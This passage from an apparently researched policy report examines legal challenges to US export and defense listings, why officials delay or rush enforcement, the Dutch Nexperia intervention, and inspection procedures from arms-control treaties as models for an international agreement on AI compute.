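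The Pentagon objected that companies with advance notice could hide their ties to China, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia accepted that officials can sometimes act before giving notice. The Supreme Court once let the government seize a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. But the Pentagon had not explained what Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list, would have hidden. Hesai also did not have to prove that its answer would have changed the result. Garcia ordered the Pentagon to give the company a proper chance to respond, but left it on the list in the meantime.

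A pallet of chips is more like the yacht than like Hesai, so courts are unlikely to require a warning before BIS detains a shipment or issues a temporary denial order. The Entity List is a harder case. Advance notice might let a company stockpile chips, but officials had inspected Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive 17 months before they listed it. A company in that position with enough ties to the United States could use Garcia's reasoning to argue that it would have learned little from advance notice.

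A listed foreign company would still have to identify a protected right. Garcia relied on a 1971 case in which a police chief had posted notices forbidding liquor stores to sell to a particular woman. An Entity List entry similarly restricts what suppliers can sell to a named buyer. But the woman had the same right to buy liquor as other residents, and a court might decide that a foreign company has no comparable right to American exports.

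### When the claim is about free speech

Alibaba won part of its case without showing that the Pentagon had been wrong to list it. Federal law bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists also represent a listed company. Fortune (2026) reported that lobbyists had to choose between the two groups of clients and dropped the Chinese companies. Alibaba sued on June 23, 2026, arguing that the law violated its First Amendment rights to speak and to petition the government.

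The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) records that Judge Eumi Lee approved a temporary agreement on July 5. The Pentagon agreed not to enforce the lobbying restriction against Alibaba while she considered the matter. On October 26 she issued a preliminary injunction blocking enforcement of the restriction. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site citing Reuters, reports that she declined to overturn the listing itself until she had examined the Pentagon's evidence.

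Alibaba therefore remains on the list, but it can again hire lobbyists to argue for its removal. The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) notes that the restriction still applies to lobbyists for the other listed companies.

Anthropic won more in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August 2026 that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Fortune expected the government to fight the ruling. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she called the government's record "slim." The record was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

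ECRA would not stop Anthropic from making a similar free speech claim against the June export letter. But the company would need evidence that officials wanted to punish it, and it couldn't use the APA to make Commerce defend its reasons. A weak explanation from Commerce might not matter, although the weakness of the memorandum counted against the Pentagon.

### Secret evidence

DJI lost its due process claim but won on a different point. To list the company, the Pentagon had to find that DJI contributed to China's defense industry. In the version of the report that DJI received, officials had blacked out everything in the section on this finding except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using facts from elsewhere in the report.

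Garcia held that a judge can't do this, because the hidden reasons might have nothing to do with those facts. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified version privately and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some access to it. A judge can at least check that secret reasons exist and make sense, but one who hears only the government's side may miss an error that the company would recognize immediately.

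Courts in Europe have gone further. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets in the European Union frozen in October 2001 after a United Nations committee named him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. He complained that nobody had told him why. In 2008, the EU Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, holding that even a measure required by the UN had to respect his right to a defense.

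The judges accepted that officials could freeze Kadi's money without warning, because he could otherwise have moved it. But they ruled that officials should have given him their reasons soon afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure. Within that time, officials sent him a summary of the reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

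Kadi sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled for him because the EU authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations he had denied in detail. It held that if a person disputes the reasons for a freeze, officials have to support at least one of them with evidence. Officials can ask to keep the evidence secret, but the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the judges look for a substitute, such as a summary, and consider how much weight to give to evidence the person could not answer.

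British courts use "special advocates," lawyers with security clearance who can see secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the party barred from seeing it. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that party, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. The UK Supreme Court held a short secret session in the case of Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, and afterwards said that the secret material had made no difference. Officials may therefore ask for secrecy more often than they need it, although a single case is weak evidence of this.

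### Proportionality

Bank Mellat won on proportionality, a ground that American companies can't normally use. In October 2009, the UK Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank, saying its services could help Iran's nuclear program. European human rights law requires such a measure to be proportionate. A court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a milder one would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm, which is close to comparing L with C.

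In June 2013, a majority of the Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury because it had not justified singling out Bank Mellat. Any Iranian bank might have unknowingly handled payments for the nuclear program, and a ban on one bank would do little if buyers could use another. The majority also held that the Treasury should have heard from the bank before imposing the ban, since it had no good practical reason not to.

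DJI made a similar argument and lost. It said that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, even though they had the same Chinese government status that the Pentagon had cited against DJI. Garcia replied that the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every comparable company before it lists one.

For chips, Garcia's approach is more practical. If BIS had to examine every similar distributor before restricting one, that distributor could finish shipping its goods in the meantime. But the British judges were right that a measure achieves less if the target's customers can easily go elsewhere, and officials can consider that without a worldwide survey.

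### How long it took and what the winners got

The table measures the time from the decision under challenge to the main ruling.

| Company or person | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 2 months | Listing blocked, then removed |
| WuXi | 2 months | Listing blocked, then removed |
| Luokung | Under 4 months | Listing blocked |
| Alibaba | Under 5 months | Lobbying restriction blocked, still listed |
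| Anthropic (Pentagon case) | 6 months | Designation ruled illegal |
| DJI | 19 months | Judge must examine the secret reasons, still listed |
| Ralls | 21 months | Right to see and answer unclassified evidence |
| Hesai | 22 months | Right to see and answer unclassified evidence, still listed |
| Changji Esquel | 24 months | Lost, still listed |
| Bank Mellat | 3 years 8 months | Ban struck down |
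| Kadi | Almost 7 years | Freeze struck down, then reimposed |

The challengers who won fastest persuaded a trial judge to block the decision before hearing the full case, usually because the evidence was visibly poor. DJI and Hesai both lost in the trial court and had to appeal. Companies that won on procedure mostly got another chance to argue their case, and the government could still reach the same decision again. Kadi won his final victory almost five years after his first, and by then the UN had already removed him from its sanctions list.

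A company that successfully challenges a US enforcement decision in court usually can't recover its losses from the government. Bank Mellat did better in Britain, where it sued the Treasury for damages after winning its case and the Treasury settled in 2019. But the EU had separately frozen the bank's assets in 2010, so the British ruling did not restore its business in Europe.

Even the fastest of these rulings, at two months, would come after a third of a 180-day temporary denial order had passed. Three such orders could run back to back in the time that DJI waited.

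### Should courts be able to review BIS more fully?

Governments give three main reasons for limiting review: judges lack expertise in security, lawsuits can expose secrets, and a suspect can move assets while the court considers the case.

Ordinary review already gives officials the benefit of the doubt, which weakens the argument from expertise. In DJI's case, Garcia let the Pentagon rely on a news article about the benefits that companies with DJI's status receive to infer that DJI was receiving state subsidies. Boasberg could see that officials had misread a percentage without needing to understand Chinese military strategy.

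Secrecy is a concern when evidence comes from an informant or an intercepted message. Judges can read such evidence privately, and Congress has expressly allowed this for the Pentagon's list. The evidence could still leak, and a judge reading it privately is less likely to catch mistakes than the company would be if it could respond. But the evidence against WuXi came from web posts and published records of drug studies, and the Pentagon did not identify any classified intelligence in the case.

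The danger that assets will disappear is the best reason to treat BIS differently. When Judge Boasberg blocked WuXi's listing, he noted that no agency had to buy anything from the company, so a mistaken order would have done limited harm. If a judge wrongly blocked an Entity List entry, the company could buy thousands of chips before an appeals court corrected the error, and nobody could get them back.

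That is a reason to be cautious about suspending a restriction during a lawsuit, but it doesn't justify leaving the evidence for the restriction unexamined. In both *Hesai* and the first *Kadi* judgment, the courts found a violation but kept the restriction in force while officials corrected the violation. A judge could do the same in a chip company's case, and end the restriction only if officials failed to give adequate reasons by a deadline. An innocent company would still lose business while it waited, but it would have a way to expose a mistake like the one about WuXi.

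The dispute predates AI chips. The previous export control statute contained a similar exemption, and an appendix to a National Academies report on that statute argued that courts could review more of Commerce's decisions without endangering national security if they avoided political questions. Under that approach, a court could review whether officials read a company's accounts correctly, though it might have to leave them to decide whether the company should have American chips.

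## Why officials delay or rush, and how this affects cooperation

Courts can review some of the restrictions that officials impose, but they can hardly ever review how long officials waited to impose them. Commerce listed Megaspeed about two years after opening its inquiry, and restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release. Differences in the evidence may explain part of that gap. But officials also worry about blame, take orders from politicians with other priorities, and run short of staff.

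### Blame avoidance

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so one visible failure can outweigh several successes. Christopher Hood extended the argument to civil servants in *The Blame Game* (2011). Civil servants can present a failure favorably, arrange for someone else to be responsible, or choose policies and routines that are hard to criticize, such as following a slow procedure exactly.

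A firm wrongly targeted by export enforcement will complain, often through lawyers, but a missed violation may never be discovered. In the earlier invented example, a diversion would do $180 million of harm and a 180-day order would cost an innocent firm $20 million, so officials should act once they are more than 10% sure. But if an official expects blame for every wrongful order and only one in 20 missed violations, and weighs the harms accordingly, the diversion counts as $9 million and the threshold rises to 20 / (20 + 9), or 69%.

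A scandal reverses the incentive, because people are now watching for diversion and few worry about the company. If the official expects blame for every missed violation but for only one in five wrongful orders, the threshold falls to 4 / (4 + 180), or about 2%, even though the evidence has not changed.

The theory that officials act to avoid blame predicts both delay and haste, so it can seem to explain everything and needs a test it could fail. If it is right, officials will rarely take a public risk to stop a danger the public hasn't noticed, and they will act soon after bad publicity even if they have learned nothing new. It would count against the theory if officials often acted early against dangers the public hadn't noticed, or often did nothing despite heavy criticism.

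Diplomacy and understaffing could also cause delays. We would expect diplomatic delays to vary with relations with Beijing, regardless of news coverage, and staffing delays to be longest at the steps that take the most work.

### Listings that Commerce did not publish

Much of the record since early 2025 is consistent with officials delaying controls for diplomatic reasons. In May 2025, BIS had drafted listings for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT and for subsidiaries of two other chipmakers, SMIC and YMTC, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Chính quyền Mỹ lên kế hoạch đưa nhiều hãng sản xuất chip*. The United States and China had just agreed in Geneva to lower tariffs for 90 days, and some officials thought new controls could damage the talks. In July, the *Financial Times*, citing current and former officials, reported that BIS had instructions to avoid tough moves on China.

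BIS still added companies to the Entity List in September 2025 and issued the affiliates rule at the end of that month. Within two weeks, China announced sweeping rare earth controls, which it later suspended in return for a suspension of the rule. BIS added no one to the Entity List from October 2025 until November 23, 2026, when it added Megaspeed.

The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that the interagency committee had approved CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and other companies for listing in 2025, but Commerce had not published the decisions. In all, the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions. BIS did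 not directly answer questions about the gap, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

Officials have a reasonable case for waiting. China can retaliate with rare earth controls that stop American factories, so that risk belongs in C, the cost of acting. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay "a positive signal" for US-China relations.

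The case for listing is much stronger for the lesser-known companies than for DeepSeek. Most suppliers have heard of DeepSeek and can be careful without a listing. One of the sources told reporters that the lesser-known companies mattered more, because American suppliers may not know what business they are in. Some of these companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. Listing an obscure parts dealer would probably also anger Beijing less than listing a national champion. Holding back the whole group suggests that officials were protecting relations with Beijing rather than weighing each company separately.

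The Megaspeed listing fits blame avoidance better. It followed press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspected the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, a suspicion Beijing calls groundless. The relationship was not evidence of where any chips had gone, yet BIS acted about two weeks after the reports. The six other companies in the notice all had some link to Megaspeed, according to a Commerce official quoted by Reuters. BIS therefore dealt with the companies in the news and did not address the backlog. Diplomacy may also explain part of this, because all seven companies were in Southeast Asia and listing them was less of an affront to Beijing.

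The response to the June report is harder for the theory to explain. The report exposed the whole backlog, and a former Commerce official said publicly that trade policy was overshadowing a critical security tool, but BIS waited another five months and then listed only the Megaspeed group. A defender of the theory could reply that the report may not have embarrassed anyone in particular, but the theory can't be tested if publicity counts only when it leads to action.

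Shared responsibility also makes blame easier to avoid. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the Megaspeed delay, while Commerce and Justice pointed to their continuing investigation. A week before the listing, BIS announced the remote access rule and said Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, according to MeriTalk. Democratic lawmakers suspect another cause of the Megaspeed delay and have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over Commerce's investigation.

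### Commerce's defense

The Commerce Department says its enforcement has become much tougher. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for calendar year 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162. BIS granted 16 new licenses for sales to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, while the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its whole term.

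Most of the rise in civil penalties in 2025 came from the $95 million Cadence settlement. Without it, penalties would have been about $13 million, compared with $10 million the year before. Cadence's violations ended in 2021, so the settlement is weak evidence of how quickly BIS responds to a new danger. The 45% rise in indictments is better evidence because no single case could have produced it, although it also reflects the work of prosecutors.

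Commerce also cites its 142 additions to the Entity List in 2025 as an achievement. That is less than a third of the 465 in fiscal year 2023, when the war in Ukraine led to many listings.

Other enforcement continued during the gap in Commerce's listings, including the Applied Materials penalty and the Supermicro indictment. Both cases were mainly against American companies or people in the American supply chain, so they carried less risk of Chinese retaliation than listing Chinese companies would have. Officials who were protecting the trade talks could pursue these cases and still hold back the listings.

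### Whether BIS has enough staff

Lack of staff is a more innocent explanation for delay. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for the Senate minority leader, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. But 104 of the 182 added positions went to a new office that deals with foreign threats to American communications and computing networks, not export controls.

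| | 2013 | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the licensing branch | 217 | 218 (2024) | Almost none |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| Positions in the enforcement branch | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 (2023) | +151% |

The licensing branch's workload rose from about 114 applications per position to about 174. In the enforcement branch, staff and end-use checks grew at nearly the same rate, so enforcement looks less strained by this measure. But the measure doesn't account for how hard the work is, and tracing servers through three shell companies takes longer than checking a machine tool in a known factory.

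BIS may not know how many people it needs. It last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a 2024 staffing estimate, BIS did not provide the model it had used. About 9% of its positions were vacant. BIS officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. Commerce agreed to draw up a long-term plan.

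Since the audit, the bureau has reported a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff with its extra enforcement money for fiscal year 2026, but it has not given a number.

A shortage of staff could explain why settlements take years and why most end-use checks happen only after goods have shipped. It could also explain some of the delay in the early months of the Megaspeed inquiry. But it is a poor explanation for the unpublished listings, because the committee had already done most of the work, and hiring more agents would not have got them published. A deadline for publishing approved listings, with a written reason for any postponement, might have led to their release.

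### Nexperia

In September 2025, the Dutch government acted quickly against Nexperia and faced the retaliation that American officials feared. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, which carmakers use in huge numbers. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The Dutch measure was not an export control but had a similar aim, because officials believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China.

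| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | The US affiliates rule extends Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia, with a 60-day grace period |
| September 30 | The Dutch economy minister issues an emergency order |
| October 1 | A Dutch court suspends Zhang without hearing him or Wingtech |
| October 4 | China bans exports of certain products from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| October 7 | The court confirms the suspension after a hearing |
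| Early November | China lets exports resume |
| November 19 | The minister suspends the order |
| February 11, 2026 | The court orders a full investigation and keeps its measures in place |

The minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which no Dutch government had invoked before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The company could continue normal production and object in court. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) adds that for a year the company could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without permission.

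Nexperia's other directors began the court case by asking the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to suspend Zhang. The judges agreed within hours. The lawyer Hennis (2025) writes in *Nexperia* that the judges had never before granted such a request without a hearing. They said they needed to freeze the situation for a few days until both sides could argue the case.

After the hearing, the judges provisionally found two reasons to doubt how Zhang was running the company. He had told Nexperia to order about €200 million of products it did not need from a struggling Chinese company in which he had an interest. Nexperia had also broken promises to the Dutch state to set up a supervisory board. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Zhang's lawyers later described him as a successful businessman guiding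 the company through geopolitical trouble.

The minister's order is evidence against a simple theory of blame avoidance. The government took a large public risk to stop suspected transfers that few people outside the company knew about, and it announced the order only on October 12. But the minister was also under pressure from Washington. GPS Daily's *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China* reports that, according to a court document, US officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption from the restrictions.

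China's export ban hurt because Nexperia made most of its wafers (the discs of silicon that hold unfinished chips) in Europe and sent most of them to China for packaging. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers. These companies had done nothing wrong, and their losses belong in C along with Nexperia's.

It is hard to tell how much of the retaliation was due to the speed of the Dutch action. China also had the American affiliates rule to respond to, and it lifted its ban after the American and Chinese presidents met. The Dutch minister then suspended his order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a response to China's "show of goodwill". Nexperia must still tell the minister when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm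 Loyens & Loeff.

A prompt hearing did not satisfy Beijing either. Wingtech got one within a week, far sooner than a company under a temporary denial order is entitled to one, but China kept its ban in place for another month. At the end of December, six weeks after the minister suspended the order, China's commerce ministry was still telling the Dutch government to "immediately correct its mistake", according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Beijing apparently objected more to Wingtech losing control of Nexperia than to the procedure used.

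In November 2025, Wingtech asked the Dutch Supreme Court to overturn the October 1 rulings, complaining that the judges had decided "in a single day" without hearing the company, according to *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle to Dutch Supreme Court* (Jha, 2025).

The measures that began as a freeze of a few days are still in force more than a year later, and Nexperia has in effect split in two. Its European headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit, citing unpaid bills, and the Chinese unit runs itself. Wingtech is suing for 8 billion yuan in China, where a court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion in the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

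On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with Nexperia and to withdraw two claims from its Chinese lawsuit. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports possible fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The Dutch intervention may have stopped knowledge and equipment from leaving Europe. But it was also meant to protect the chip supply, which the dispute that followed interrupted.

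### Does fair procedure make people and companies cooperate?

Defenders of procedure often argue that people are more willing to obey an authority they think treats them fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler made this case in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and their views of legitimacy depended more on fair treatment than on whether they got what they wanted. But Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behavior, and the link between legitimacy and obedience may exist because law-abiding people think better of the police.

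*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle and colleagues, 2013) addresses part of that problem through an experiment in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomly divided 60 roadside breath-testing operations into two groups of 30. In one group, officers followed a script to explain the test, invite the driver's views and show respect. In a survey, drivers who heard the script rated the police more favorably and said they were more willing to comply. However, only about 13% of the roughly 21,000 drivers returned the survey, and it did not measure whether they actually obeyed the law.

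Later trials had mixed results. When MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' trust in and satisfaction with the police fell compared with the control group, perhaps because officers resented the way their managers had introduced it. In Turkey, Sahin and colleagues (2017) found that courteous traffic stops improved drivers' opinions of the stop but not of the police in general. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) studied 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Recorded crime was 14% lower where officers had received intensive training in fair treatment, but residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime without changing attitudes in the way Tyler's theory predicts.

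Studies of regulation are closer to export controls. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) compared the views of Australian nursing home managers with the homes' later inspection results. Of several aspects of fairness, only the managers' sense that they could influence the process predicted better compliance. That supports giving a company a real chance to answer, and suggests that politeness alone achieves little.

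Kristina Murphy (2004) studied Australians who had invested in tax schemes they believed were legal. Years later, the tax office disallowed their deductions and demanded the money back with penalties. In her survey of 2,292 investors, those who distrusted the tax office were more likely to resist it, and many thought it had treated them unfairly. BIS risks a similar reaction when it tells companies that an old chip rule always covered remote access. But Murphy's investors were individuals with their own savings at stake, and her survey can't establish that unfair treatment caused the resistance.

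Pressure can also make companies cooperate. Short and Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), studied a US environmental program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. The same may be true of chip companies, since Nvidia cut off Megaspeed soon after the government asked for its sales records.

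These findings apply best to manufacturers and cloud companies that deal with BIS year after year and can correct their mistakes. Courteous treatment won't persuade a professional smuggler to confess. None of the studies tested governments, which have armies, industries and voters to consider. The Nexperia case suggests that states care more about what they stand to lose than about whether they were heard.

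### Whether allies and suppliers share less after abrupt action

Direct evidence on information sharing is scarce because governments and companies rarely disclose what they tell each other or withhold. Some allies have kept cooperating after sudden American measures. Singaporean officers joined the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, two months after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including Singapore. But Singapore has its own reasons to investigate smuggling, and one inspection can't show what its officials chose not to share.

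BIS has also used trade agreements to require other countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement. Such agreements can produce formal cooperation even where trust is low. BIS's annual report still describes a lack of alignment with allies, especially over chipmaking equipment.

Cooperation broke down most clearly inside Nexperia. After the Dutch intervention, headquarters said it had repeatedly tried and failed to contact the Chinese unit. The unit replied that headquarters had deleted its employees' email accounts and cut off their access to computer systems. A year later, the officials the court had appointed to run Nexperia accused Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks about the company's future. The two sides were already in conflict before the intervention, so the emergency measures were not the only cause of the breakdown, but they left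 nobody able to vouch for both halves of the company.

Unilateral decisions have hurt cooperation within the US government too. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven export licenses without consulting them. They discovered the changes only while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS said it had removed conditions from five of the seven, because the conditions were redundant or did not apply. Officials at the reviewing departments also had trouble getting BIS's reports on foreign buyers, and sometimes recommended denying a license just to trigger a dispute process in which BIS had to share what it knew. A phone call before each change would have taken BIS a few minutes, while every disputed application took up several departments' time and kept an exporter waiting.

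## Suspected violations of an international agreement on compute

In every case so far, a government has acted against a company or its managers. Under an international agreement on computing power, the suspect could be a government. No such agreement exists, but since 2025 researchers have published several proposals that borrow heavily from the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons.

### What changes when the suspect is a state

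Investigators depend on the cooperation of the state they suspect. A court can order a company to hand over its records and send officers to seize its servers, but nobody can do that to a powerful state that refuses. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its authority, and it has no police. A state can usually also withdraw from a treaty.

The accuser may be a rival that would like to see the suspect's models or slow down its research. The accuser may also have the best evidence, since rivals spy on each other, but it may be unwilling to show it to anyone.

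If the United States forced China to halt its data centers over a violation that never happened, China might leave the agreement, and then nobody's computing would be limited. A missed violation could also end the agreement, because other countries would start training larger models to keep up. Both harms in the threshold formula are therefore very large, which favors measures that stop the computing without declaring the suspect guilty.

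### Chemical weapons: questions first, then inspectors

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member ask the treaty's Executive Council of 41 member states to obtain an explanation from another member. The council must forward the question within 24 hours. The suspect has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. If the accuser still has doubts 60 days after the request, it can ask for a special session of all the members.

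The deadline produces an answer, but it may not settle the dispute. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin, according to Infobae's *Alemania, Francia y Reino Unido acusan a Rusia de asesinar al líder* (2026). On March 5, the same five countries sent Russia a formal request for clarification, probably about his death. *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026), from the OPCW, the organization that runs the treaty, shows that Russia replied on March 13, two days early. France followed up on May 4, 60 days after the request.

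Russia had already denied the accusation and argued that toxins fall under a different treaty, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения в отравлении*. RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026) reports that in July Russia's envoy was still rejecting claims that the country would not cooperate, saying it had given all its explanations on time.

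A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory without asking for clarification first. The suspected member gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the suspect can vote.

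Getting inside takes much longer than 12 hours. BIS escorts inspectors at civilian sites in the United States, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) gives these time limits for a site that the host country has not declared:

| Step | Latest time after the inspectors land |
|---|---|
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours |
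| Inspectors go inside | 108 hours |
| The inspection ends | 192 hours |

The process can take eight and a half days, including the 12 hours' notice. The final report may follow up to 30 days later.

The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

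These rules would need major changes for a data center. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test the soil and air while the computers stay off, but in a data center they would need to examine the computers themselves. Watching the gates would not help much, because someone could send a trained model out over the network. Inspectors would need a way to preserve activity logs and record outgoing network traffic during the hours before they get inside.

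No country has requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The threat of one may have deterred some violations. But an accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the council can consider making it pay for an abusive request. Members have instead asked for less confrontational missions, including some in Syria, Germany and the United Kingdom. The organization's staff "cannot initiate any investigation" themselves (OPCW, 2025).

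An inspection might also start late. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had provided no usable visa information. If countries negotiate an agreement with deadlines measured in hours, they also have to complete this paperwork in advance.

### Nuclear inspections and the return of sanctions on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a "special inspection" if a country's reports and routine inspections don't give it enough information. It has used this power twice, including in 1992, when Romania's new government invited it to examine work done under the previous one.

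In the other case, the agency asked North Korea in February 1993 for access to two sites that might hold evidence of undeclared plutonium production. American satellite photographs had helped identify the sites, which North Korea said were military and unrelated to nuclear work. The agency's board backed the request and gave the country a month to comply. On March 12, about a month after the request, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended the withdrawal, but the inspectors never got the access they requested.

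The accusation was well founded, since North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. The agency had acted fairly quickly and on good evidence, but it could not force the country to open the sites. Even cooperative countries like to control access. Under US rules in the eCFR, for example, the agency can make special inspections at additional places only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in coordination with other federal agencies, finds access necessary.

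The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a deadline for access to suspicious sites to prevent endless delay. Its supporters said Iran could delay access for up to 24 days, while the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* put the maximum at 54. Supporters also pointed out that uranium leaves traces that inspectors can detect long afterwards. A training run, by contrast, might leave only computer logs, which the operator can delete.

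The deal also came with an unusually strong way to restore UN sanctions, known as "snapback". A participant could notify the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so an accuser with a veto could restore the sanctions alone.

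Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27, New York time.

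The 30 days gave Iran a chance to respond, but they were a small part of the dispute. The three European countries had begun a formal complaint under the deal in January 2020, more than five years earlier, and acted when their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire in October 2025. An expiry date can force a decision, but it may also push an accuser to act while talks are still possible.

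Although the process was fast, Iran, Russia and China disputed its result and said the sanctions had no legal force. Iran also said its September agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections no longer applied. The sanctions increased the pressure on Iran but did not give inspectors better access.

| Procedure | Main deadline | What can stop it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons clarification | 10 days to answer | Nothing, but the answer may be useless | Used against Russia in 2021 and 2026, among other cases |
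| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice, up to 108 hours to get inside | A three-quarters vote | Never |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed deadline | The suspect's refusal | Twice, once by invitation and once refused |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | A resolution that the accuser may be able to veto | Once, after the council rejected a US attempt in 2020 |

### Proposals for compute

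*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

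The draft would give a suspected country five days to clarify, down from 10 in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and require it to acknowledge the question within 36 hours. If the accusing country is not satisfied, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves the inspection, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year.

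The weak point is that the council would have to approve inspections. It would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. A member suspected of a violation could therefore veto the inspection of its own site, reject the proposed inspectors, block a finding that it had broken the agreement and veto a pause ordered by the treaty's technical staff.

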